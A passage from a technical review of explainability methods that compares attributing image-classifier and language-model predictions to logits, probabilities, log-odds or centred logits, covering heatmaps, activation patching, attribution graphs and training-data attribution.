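Accuracy hardly changed, while localization rose by 18 to 40 percentage points. For CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, localization rose from 19% to 51%. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, also improved. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on standard networks trained without labels. In a deletion test on standard networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation improved reliably. On vision transformers, three other methods gained 0.4 to 15.7 points in localization.

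Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that shift invariance explains the gap, and two details of their set-up make this plausible. They trained the new layers with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing constrained the shift common to all classes. The localization score also counts only positive attributions, so a shift that makes attributions positive over more of the image directly lowers the score. But binary training also changes what each class's weights learn, because every image of a cat becomes a counterexample for "dog". A cleaner test would subtract the average logit from the cross-entropy model's logits and measure how much of the gap closes.

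Retraining also produces a different model. Oh and Noh keep the original softmax layer for classification and train a parallel layer with binary losses only for the heatmaps. This doesn't change accuracy, but the heatmap explains a layer that isn't used to classify.

Oh and Noh's results are also mixed. They measured the average drop in the network's confidence when it saw only the highlighted regions of car photographs. Their layer reduced this drop from 56.1% to 10.0% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but increased it from 31.5% to 43.6% for the original CAM method. When Grad-CAM was used to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, the layer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16 but lowered it by less than one point on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Their method also discards negative weights before drawing the map, so the binary loss may not account for all of the improvement.

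### Removing the shift from an existing model

A user can avoid retraining by choosing a target score in which g cancels. The centred logit subtracts the plain average over all n classes:

$$z_c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_j = \log p_c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log p_j$$

The right-hand side shows that the probabilities determine this score. Like the logit difference and the log-odds, it stays the same when the same amount is added to every logit, and it does not saturate as the softmax does.

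Centring is easy with a linear last layer, because it only requires subtracting the average weight vector and average bias from those of each class, once. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* includes a proof that centring the weights leaves the softmax and the cross-entropy unchanged. Researchers who study the internals of language models also centre the logits themselves. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses centring to remove the one direction that has no effect on the softmax.

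Setpal and Liu apply the idea to heatmaps. Their ContrastiveCAMs subtract one class's HiResCAM map from another's, and an averaged version gives the map for the centred logit. Adding the same pattern to every class's map changes neither. Setpal and Liu prove that the full set of differences for a class also determines its probability. In the running example, dog's logit exceeds cat's by 0.7 and rabbit's by 1.8, so dog's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-0.7} + e^{-1.8}) \approx 0.60$.

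A class's centred logit (its logit minus the average logit) doesn't determine its probability. Dog's centred logit is 0.83 in the running example, but centred logits of (0.83, 3.00, −3.83) would give dog a probability of 0.10. An attribution map for the centred logit can therefore look the same whether the model predicts that class or another one.

More than one score is shift invariant. Subtracting any weighted average of the logits removes g, as long as the weights are fixed and sum to 1, and the choice of weights determines how much each rival class affects the score. The centred logit weights every class equally, which makes it Wang and Wang's mean contrast scaled down by a constant. It gives the leash and the muzzle 1.33 each and the fur 0.

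If we add a fourth class, teapot, that the model gives almost no probability and that none of the features affect, the centred logit's values become 1.5 for the leash, 1.25 for the muzzle and 0.75 for the fur. The log-odds values stay at almost exactly 2, 2.5 and 0, because the log-odds weights each rival by its probability. In a model with a thousand classes, most of the average subtracted to centre a logit comes from classes like teapot.

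## What have direct comparisons on image classifiers found?

Given the softmax algebra, the logit maps for two similar classes should look alike, because both classes rely on the same parts of the image, while the probability maps should show what distinguishes them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) gave early examples in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, using AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet.

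Their method, prediction difference analysis, is an elaborate form of occlusion. It replaces a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with ten random samples of what could plausibly be there, given the surrounding pixels. It averages the network's output over the samples and compares that average with the output for the original image. They measured the change in the log-odds after the softmax and the change in the logit before it.

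Zintgraf and colleagues drew a logit map and a log-odds map for each of an image's three highest-scoring classes. When the classes were similar, such as dog breeds, the logit maps looked very similar and the log-odds maps looked rather different. For a photograph of elephants, where the top three classes were all kinds of elephant, the logit maps highlighted features that the three kinds share, while the log-odds maps showed that the ears distinguished them. They presented a few selected images and didn't measure the difference between the maps.

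Their log-odds can also saturate. They avoided zero probabilities by adjusting each probability slightly, using the number of training images and classes. With ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, the adjusted probability can't exceed about 0.9992. If removing a patch lowers the true log-odds from 12 to 9, the adjusted log-odds falls by only about 0.14. This matters little for the elephants if the probability is spread over several classes, but it would hide much of the evidence for a confident prediction.

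### Nudging pixels along the gradient

Wang and Wang ran the first large test, using nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed each pixel by a tiny fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, in one, two or ten steps. They compared the gradients of four target scores: the plain logit, the mean contrast, the max contrast and their own weighted contrast, whose gradient points in the same direction as the probability's.

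The logit and probability gradients can have opposite signs when a pixel raises a rival class's logit more than the target's. Suppose brightening a pixel raises dog's logit at a rate of 1 and cat's at a rate of 3. With the running example's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, this lowers dog's probability at a rate of 0.30. Following the logit's gradient would therefore brighten the pixel, while following the probability's gradient would darken it.

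Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the networks' accuracy more than following any of the other three scores. Changes in the target's logit didn't match changes in accuracy, because a higher logit doesn't help if another class's logit rises more.

This result is nearly guaranteed for small changes, because when every pixel may change by the same small amount, changing each one in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the score fastest. The test confirms that logit and probability gradients point in usefully different directions in real networks, but it can't show which one better explains the original prediction.

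Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test and found the same pattern, after correcting three errors in Wang and Wang's description of it. The printed update formula used the gradient at the original image for every step, so ten small steps would have made the same change as one large step. The corrected formula recomputes the gradient after each step. The printed limits on pixel values swapped the minimum and maximum, which would have let pixels leave the valid range. Wang and Wang had also allowed each pixel to change by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, not by 0.001 as their paper states. Both amounts are less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

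In the reproduction, the max contrast behaved like the weighted contrast and raised probability and accuracy, while the mean contrast behaved like the plain logit and mainly raised the logit. The centred logit is the mean contrast on a smaller scale, so this result counts against it too. Centring removes an arbitrary shift, but in these networks it adds little information about the competing classes that matter.

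The heatmaps in both papers agree. Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs were almost identical for the mean contrast and the plain logit. Wang and Wang explain that the maps of the 199 rival classes mostly cancel out when averaged. This fits the earlier argument that plain gradient descent keeps the average of the classes' weight vectors small.

The max contrast has a different weakness, which is that its maps for the two most likely classes are exact opposites and so can't show anything about a third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third class, shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more than the ani.

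### Keeping only the highlighted regions

Wang and Wang's second experiment used five datasets of classes that are hard to tell apart. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on each dataset and applied Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, so that the maps had both positive and negative regions. They selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They then kept only the regions that were positive for a class in its map, blurred the rest, and ran the network again. In a second version, they kept only the negative regions.

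Their measure is the relative probability, a class's share of the combined probability of the original top two classes. If a map for the runner-up is good, the runner-up's share should rise when only the map's positive regions are kept and fall when only its negative regions are kept. The table shows the runner-up's average share, with Eriksson and colleagues' reproduction in the last row.

| Dataset | Original image | Positive regions kept, logit map | Positive regions kept, probability map | Negative regions kept, logit map | Negative regions kept, probability map |
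|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (200 birds) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Stanford Cars (196 cars) | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Flower-102 (102 flowers) | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| FGVC (100 aircraft) | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| CUB-200, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

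The logit map failed half of the test, because keeping the regions it marked as negative for the runner-up raised the runner-up's share on every dataset. On CUB-200, these regions raised it slightly more than the regions marked as positive did.

Part of this rise may come from the blurring itself rather than from evidence for the runner-up. Blurring most of a bird removes much of what distinguishes the top two classes, which tends to move both shares toward 0.5. That alone could explain a rise from 0.290 to 0.406. It can't explain the probability map's results, because the runner-up's share rose well past 0.5 in one version and fell in the other.

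The gap is smaller for the top class. On CUB-200, its share rose from 0.710 to 0.752 with the positive regions of the logit map, and to 0.845 with those of the probability map. It fell to 0.440 with the negative regions of the logit map, and to 0.248 with those of the probability map. Replacing the removed pixels with black or with the image's average colour instead of blurring them gave similar results.

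An example from Wang and Wang shows how a logit map can mislead. A network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. The logit maps for both classes highlighted the bird. When Wang and Wang blurred the regions marked as evidence against albatross in its logit map, the probability of albatross fell from 0.221 to 0.013, because what remained favoured the fulmar even more. Blurring the regions marked as evidence against albatross in the probability map raised its probability to 0.835.

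Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both maps, because otherwise a map with a larger positive region would keep more of the image. This also makes the comparison less sensitive to a shift common to all logits. The change seemed to have only a minor effect. The gap also appeared with XGradCAM, where the runner-up's share was 0.504 for the logit and 0.785 for the probability. The gap was smaller, at 0.560 and 0.738, with a method that multiplies each activation by its gradient.

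Eriksson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Wang and Wang claimed that ordinary logit maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but in the reproduction, the negative areas were much larger in every selected image. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its method for drawing them. They also had to use other photographs, because their network didn't give the runner-up classes in the original ones a high enough probability. The original paper didn't link to any code or mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalization (a standard way to stabilize training), which Eriksson and colleagues learned from a partial code repository.

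All these shares are functions of a logit difference between two classes, so the test favours scores that compare classes, as Eriksson and colleagues point out themselves. But the logit map's sign errors matter to any user who reads a negative region as evidence against a class.

### Switching a path method to logits

Kim and colleagues report the clearest comparison for a path method, Spectral Integrated Gradients. The method normally explains the probability, and their published code applies the softmax before taking gradients. They reran it on the logit for three datasets (ImageNet, pet breeds and flower species) and three networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3).

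DiffID is the model's average confidence as pixels are added to an image in order of attribution, minus its average confidence as pixels are removed in that order. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network. The average drop was 0.129, almost a third of the method's average score of about 0.41 with the probability.

Kim and colleagues add that the switch didn't change the ranking of the methods, but they only describe rerunning their own method. Averaged over the nine settings in their main results, Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts its path from a blurred image, scores 0.39, and standard Integrated Gradients scores 0.29. At about 0.28, the logit version of the new method would fall below both. The ranking can have stayed the same only if the other methods also switched to logits and lost a similar amount, and the paper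 gives no figures for them.

The new path improves on standard Integrated Gradients by about 0.12, slightly less than the method loses when the target score switches from the probability to the logit. A benchmark that let each method use its usual target score could therefore rank the methods largely by their choice of score.

The paper attributes the drop to "saturated logits", whose gradients it calls vanishingly small or unstable, but the softmax saturates the probability, not the logit. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses logits because the softmax's derivative vanishes when a language model is highly confident of the next token.

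Miglani and colleagues' analysis of flat stretches in the logit suggests a better explanation, which is that the probability does better because it saturates. If the probability is already close to 1 on such a stretch, the softmax suppresses the noisy gradients there.

Two other causes could contribute. The probability map leaves out features that support all classes equally, and DiffID measures probabilities, so it favors maps made for probabilities. Running the method on the log-odds would help separate the causes, because the log-odds compares classes but lacks the factor p(1 − p). If DiffID recovered, the comparison with other classes would be responsible, but if it stayed low, the path weighting would be the more likely cause.

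Kim and colleagues also used bounding boxes and other measures of location to test whether the maps from their usual version highlight the object. They don't report these tests for the logit version, although the tests don't depend on the model's probabilities.

### Tests of location favour logits for some methods

Wang and Wang conclude from their experiments that logit maps locate the object better, while probability maps highlight the contrast between classes. They warn against preferring a map just because it matches the object, since a network may rely on something else in the picture.

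*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* avoids that problem by using networks with a backdoor, which have learned to output a chosen class whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern, appears in the image. The tester knows which pixels caused the output and can measure how much of the trigger an attribution map recovers.

In the benchmark, Grad-CAM and its relatives produced more accurate maps when explaining probabilities, while methods based on input gradients or integration localized better when explaining logits. The remaining experiments used different scores for the two groups.

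For integration methods, this is the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result, which may be because the two tests measure different things. A trigger is meant to override everything else in the image, so a map can locate it by showing only what raised the chosen class's logit, without comparing classes. A map scores higher on DiffID when it highlights the pixels that change the probability, including those that do so by lowering another class's logit.

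The benchmark also reports that the difference between logit and probability maps shrinks as the number of classes grows. In Wang and Wang's table, however, the difference with the positive regions kept rises steadily from 0.21 for the dataset with 100 classes to 0.37 for the one with 200. Five datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, but they show that the choice of score can still matter when there are many classes. Wang and Wang selected images with a strong runner-up class, and the number of *plausible* classes probably matters more than the total, since a network with a thousand classes may still split most of its probability between two breeds of dog.

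### Where does the choice matter most?

Eriksson and colleagues tested this by repeating the blurring experiment on CUB-200 images whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1. The top class started with an average share of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 for the logit map and 0.979 for the probability map, so the two looked equally good. Keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, respectively, a gap of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for the undecided images.

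So the maps are not interchangeable, even for confident predictions. The results on positive regions were nearly tied partly because a share of 0.985 has almost no room to rise. But the logit map was good enough to preserve the prediction, which is all many users want from a heatmap. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* also found only small differences between the two scores, mostly in favour of the logit, in a ResNet-18 ablation that didn't select for undecided images.

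In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues found a similar dependence in a vision transformer they fine-tuned on Food-101. This kind of network divides the image into patches and lets every patch draw information from every other. Grad-CAM mostly produced maps unrelated to the image, with either score. Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. It tracks how information flows between patches by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, each weighted by its gradient.

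When the transformer gave pad thai and rice similar probabilities, rollout highlighted the noodles for pad thai and the rice for rice, and explaining the probability instead of the logit made the maps more detailed. When one class dominated and several others had probabilities of about 0.05, as in an example with sushi and ramen, the two scores gave similar maps. These are again selected examples without measurements. Because rollout multiplies gradients from several layers, it isn't linear in the gradient, so its probability map isn't exactly a weighted contrast of its logit maps.

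Two animals in view can cause the same problem as the two foods in the pad thai example. In the earlier photograph, only the logit's map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog. The dog region may raise the "tiger cat" logit a little, but it raises the logits for dog breeds much more, so it lowers the probability of "tiger cat".

When species are closely related, a user may want to know what distinguishes one from a particular lookalike. *Finer-CAM* (2025) replaces the logit in Grad-CAM and similar methods with its difference from the logit of a similar class. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are birds with similar bodies but differently coloured wings, and the difference map highlighted the wings. A setting controls the weight given to the similar class, from none (a plain logit) to a full difference. Only the full difference cancels a shift common to all logits, so at lower weights part of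 the shift remains in the score.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) compares the target class with all its rivals and offers several ways to combine the rivals' logits. Its "Mean baseline" gives the mean contrast. Another option, which the paper recommends when a single rival dominates, uses the log-odds as the target score, so its map matches the probability's map after rescaling.

The choice can also matter when the network is confident, if the user explains a class other than the predicted one. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 99% for a photograph of a dog, the probability map for "cat" compares cat with many unlikely rivals. Their maps may largely cancel, so the result can look much like the logit map. The probability map for "dog" compares dog almost entirely with cat, because cat holds nearly all of the remaining probability. It therefore shows which parts of the image favoured cat over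 dog, which the logit map for "dog" leaves out. Eriksson and colleagues suggest using contrastive maps for such mistakes, but they tested only the top class on confident images.

The choice of output score matters least for a classifier with a single output, because its only logit is already the log-odds. One example is the logistic regression that Zintgraf and colleagues used to tell brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people.

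## Which score is explained when a language model predicts the next word?

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. Most of the evidence for one token is often evidence for many others too. In the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" makes almost any verb ending in "-ing" more likely. An explanation of the logit for "barking" therefore attributes much of it to "from", although "from" doesn't explain why "barking" scores higher than "crying" or "walking".

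This prompt comes from Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). They found that gradient times input, applied to the predicted token alone, usually gave the most credit to the word just before the prediction. When they explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the credit moved to "dog". When the alternative was "walking", it moved to "stop".

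For example, suppose there are only four possible next tokens, with logits of 6 for "barking", 4 for "crying", 4 for "walking" and 1 for "the". Each word in the prompt adds a fixed amount to each logit.

| Word | Effect on the logits (barking, crying, walking, the) | Logit of "barking" | "Barking" minus "crying" | "Barking" minus "walking" | Log-odds, gradient | Log-odds, word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
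| from | (5, 5, 5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| dog | (3, 0, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| stop | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.45 |

Attribution for the logit ranks "from" first because it counts everything that raises the score of "barking", including what raises the other verbs equally. Attribution for a logit difference counts only what raises "barking" more than another verb, and for each difference it singles out one word.

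With the log-odds, the credit "from" gets depends on whether it is measured by gradient or by removal. In the full prompt, almost all of the remaining probability is on the other two verbs, which "from" supports as much as it supports "barking", so its gradient is close to zero. Removing "from" makes "the" as likely as "barking", so "from" gets more credit than "stop" when measured by removal. A gradient compares the target token with its current alternatives, most of which already fit the grammar, while removing a word can bring back alternatives that the grammar had excluded. The logit difference avoids this problem because it compares the target token with one fixed alternative.

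### Does naming an alternative help?

Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods: the size of the gradient for each prompt token, gradient times input, and erasure, which replaces a token's embedding with zeros. In each, they took the output for the predicted token and subtracted the output for an alternative token (the "foil"). For the first method, they subtracted the gradients before taking absolute values, so shared evidence could cancel. Their formula allows any model output, and they give the logit as an example. Evidence that raises both tokens' logits equally always cancels when the output is the logit, but generally doesn't when it is the probability.

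Yin and Neubig first tested the explanations on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is correct and "Many teenagers were helping herself" is wrong, so an explanation of "themselves" should highlight "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the decisive word for five grammatical phenomena, and used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Overall, contrastive explanations matched the decisive words better than ordinary explanations, which didn't always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive explanations was larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction.

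The rules mark the word that decides between the two options, so the test suits contrastive explanations by design. An ordinary explanation can fail the test and still correctly identify what raised the predicted token's logit.

In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt, two possible next words and an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. They gave 4,000 answers, and GPT-2 had been wrong in half of the cases.

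| Explanation shown | Correct guesses (%) | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Explanations rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations had a statistically significant advantage, but it was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than chance, whichever explanation they saw. The students had to choose between two named words, which is the comparison a contrastive explanation addresses. The results therefore support using logit differences for such questions but provide little evidence about open-ended ones.

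A user can't check all 50,000 alternatives to a word, but many of them lead to similar explanations. Yin and Neubig explained predictions of common words against each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens, using 500 sentences per word, and grouped the alternatives by the similarity of their explanations. For "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "man", another contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". One member of a group can probably stand in for the rest. Choosing a group means choosing which property of the word to explain, such as its gender or whether it names something alive.

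### Measuring what one component does

Researchers also attribute predictions to parts of the model, such as its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a common method called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's output with its output from the clean run. If this brings back the answer "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The size of its effect depends on how the researcher measures the shift back to "Paris".

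Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three measures: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, and the KL divergence from the clean run. The KL divergence compares whole distributions. It is zero when a run gives every token the same probability as the clean run, and otherwise positive:

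$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_k P_{\text{clean}}(k)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(k)}{P(k)}$$

In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda tested where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had pointed to the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing its landmark with another, restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, and added up the effects at each position. The effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used random noise to corrupt the prompt instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so switching to logit difference made the middle tokens look more important.

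Measuring effects on probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", but two of its heads, known as negative name movers, make that answer less likely. In one version of the test, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which required a fall of at least 0.027. One of the negative heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was detected using either the logit difference or the KL divergence. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability.

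The softmax saturates when the probability is near zero, and using the log-probability would avoid this. But the log-probability of "Mary" also rises when an attention head raises the logits of names in general. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it cancels this general increase and isolates the choice between the two names.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds an argument based on the model's structure. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the logits are almost a linear function of the final total. A component can therefore add 1 to a logit difference whatever the other components have done. But its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

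But the logit difference can improve even when a patch only disrupts the model. Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 12 and 8 in the clean run and 8 and 12 in the corrupted run, with 50,000 other tokens at 0. A disruptive patch might halve all the logits in the corrupted run, which would raise the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" from −4 to −2.

| Measure | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, logits halved |
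|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.28 | −4.28 | −6.83 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.754 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 2.96 | 4.61 |

The patch has recovered a quarter of the lost performance as measured by the logit difference, but has made performance worse by the other three measures. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits or log-probabilities as well. They suggest computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

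The KL divergence is better suited to questions about the model's whole output. It also penalizes an explanation for leaving out a negative component, an omission that would otherwise make the explanation appear to restore more than the model's full performance. But it picks up changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

Accuracy is too coarse for finding components that contribute only part of an effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies patches to single directions inside a model, reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the right and wrong names, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. A patch that lowered the difference to 0.5 would remove 86% of it, but the right name would still be more likely. The paper's preferred measure is therefore the fractional drop in logit difference rather than the share of predictions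 that a patch flips.

### The output nodes of attribution graphs

In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute made of "features", units that are easier to interpret and mostly inactive on any one prompt. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to nodes for output logits. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to the next. They held the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, which makes these contributions linear, so they can be added up. A probability couldn't be used as an output node in the same way, because the softmax isn't linear.

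The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output logits. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The choice of output score therefore determines which features readers see.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the calculation for graphs of this type. A token's logit is its unembedding vector multiplied by the final residual stream. The calculation starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so the target score is a centred logit. Most of the 50,000 tokens in the average are irrelevant to the prompt, so subtracting it removes little of the evidence shared by a small group of plausible tokens. In the earlier example, "from" would keep nearly all of its credit for "barking".

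In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "say DAG" and for being inside an acronym both have positive edges to the "DAG" logit. The acronym features probably support many other acronyms too, but the edges to this one logit can't show that.

A graph with several output nodes can be used to compare two tokens. Because the edges are linear, subtracting a feature's edge to "crying" from its edge to "barking" gives its direct contribution to the logit difference, and the average vector cancels. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the graph has a single output node, so explaining why a particular alternative scored lower requires adding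 a node for it.

*ADAG* (2026), a system that builds and labels such graphs automatically, selects neurons using the sum of the top few logits, which is almost the opposite of a contrast. For the three verbs in the example, "from" would score 15, "dog" 6 and "stop" 4. A neuron that raised "barking" by 3 and lowered "crying" by 3 would score zero and drop out of the graph, even though it strongly affects the choice between them. The sum makes sense for finding what makes a whole set of continuations likely.

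Other researchers target the model's full output instead of a single token. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the part of the model, at a given size, that best approximates this output in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (its most likely tokens). This result describes how much of the model a prediction needs, but it doesn't distinguish one likely token from another.

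### Why Layer-wise Target Propagation stops at the logit

*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from March 2026, sends a token's unembedding vector backward through the model to score every prompt token and component in a single pass. It explains the logit rather than the probability, partly to avoid the softmax's vanishing gradient and partly to limit approximation error. The method replaces each non-linear step with a linear one, and an error at the final softmax would spread through the whole network because no linear connection bypasses that step. Attention layers also contain a softmax, but the content they move has its own linear path.

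The negative name movers are only partly an example of the suppression that explaining a logit misses, though the paper uses them as one. A head that lowers the logit of "Mary" gets a negative score when that logit is explained. The explanation misses heads that make "Mary" more likely by lowering the logit of "John".

The paper's tests measure the probability of the correct token, so they can show the effect of this omission. On the names task with Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the roughly 0.001% of components that the method ranked most important raised this probability to more than 140% of its original value. The probability then fell as components that work against the answer were restored. The paper attributes the fall partly to explaining logits. Over the whole curve, the method scored 86.9, lower than the 92.9 for a simple ranking of attention heads by activation, although the paper claims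 the best result on this task.

On a set of factual prompts, the method scored 123.5, compared with 92.8 for the next best. A score above 100 is possible because leaving out opposing components makes the model more confident than it was originally. This is a success if the aim is to find what supports the answer, but the extra confidence would count as an error under KL divergence.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* leaves the attribution of probabilities to future work and mentions temperature scaling as a possible remedy for the vanishing gradient. It may be easier to change the vector that the method sends back, since its backward rules are linear in that vector when the activations are held fixed. Sending back the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John" would explain the logit difference. Subtracting the probability-weighted average of all the rivals' vectors instead would explain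 the log-odds. Both approaches, which the paper doesn't test, would include suppressed rivals without passing through the final softmax.

### Tracing a prediction to training documents

Attribution can also divide credit among a model's training documents. Many such methods are based on influence functions, which estimate how much a training document lowered the loss on a question. Influence functions compare the gradients of the question's loss and the document's loss with respect to the model's weights, and usually correct for the curvature of the loss.

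The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, contains the factor 1 − p, which the gradient of the log-odds does not. Rescaling removes this factor from a heatmap for one prediction, but a document's gradient is an average over all its tokens, each with its own factor. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 has a factor of 0.01, and one that it predicts with probability 0.20 has a factor of 0.80, so the less certain token gets 80 times the weight. A token that states a fact the model has learned well is therefore likely to get almost no weight.

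*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, tested what happens without the factor. The study trained a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so that the documents stating each fact were known. It then measured recall. If 50 documents stated a fact, recall was the share of them that appeared among the method's top 50. These are the results for a simple dot product of gradients, with 50 facts and added decoy documents that copied the wording of the questions:

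| Tokens counted in each document | Recall, cross-entropy | Recall, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| The 10 highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Neither change was enough alone. Removing the factor restores the important tokens' weight, but they still make up a small part of the average. Making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the settings. In a second task, the invented facts were rules for sorting objects. With cross-entropy, the names of the objects scored highest in one relevant document. With log-odds, the words that stated the outcome scored highest, and the document moved from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

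The study also used an existing collection of facts, FTRACE-TREX. It removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means that the attribution method found documents that contributed more to this accuracy. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for the TRAK method. Using log-odds and counting only the top tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for the dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, an influence-function method. Counting only the top tokens changed the result by at most six points, so log-odds accounted for most of the gain.

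TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, already computed gradients of the log-odds. But it then multiplied each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of the document's tokens, to approximate the influence on the cross-entropy. The 2026 study dropped this multiplication after an ablation showed better results without it.

In theory, the multiplication is correct. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so a well-predicted token hardly changes the weights near the end of training. But the model may have learned that token from the document earlier, when its probability was still low, and a gradient from the finished model doesn't reflect this. The retraining results suggest that using the log-odds partly corrects the problem. However, these results come from questions with one-token answers, and a plain keyword search also did well on the invented facts because the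 documents and questions shared distinctive names.

The same weighting affects explanations of longer answers. To find which words in a prompt led to a whole sentence, users often add up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens. The gradient of that sum gives each token a weight of 1 − p, so it mostly explains the tokens with low probability. If a name has a probability near 1 but the comma after it has a much lower one, the heatmap may mostly show which words led to the comma. Adding up the log-odds instead would weight the two equally.

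## What changes when the model is a policy that chooses actions?

If a policy picks its actions through a softmax, the algebra for classifiers applies unchanged. But agents trained by reinforcement learning often also have outputs that estimate future reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups feature-importance methods by technique, such as saliency maps and SHAP, but the same technique can explain at least four different numbers.

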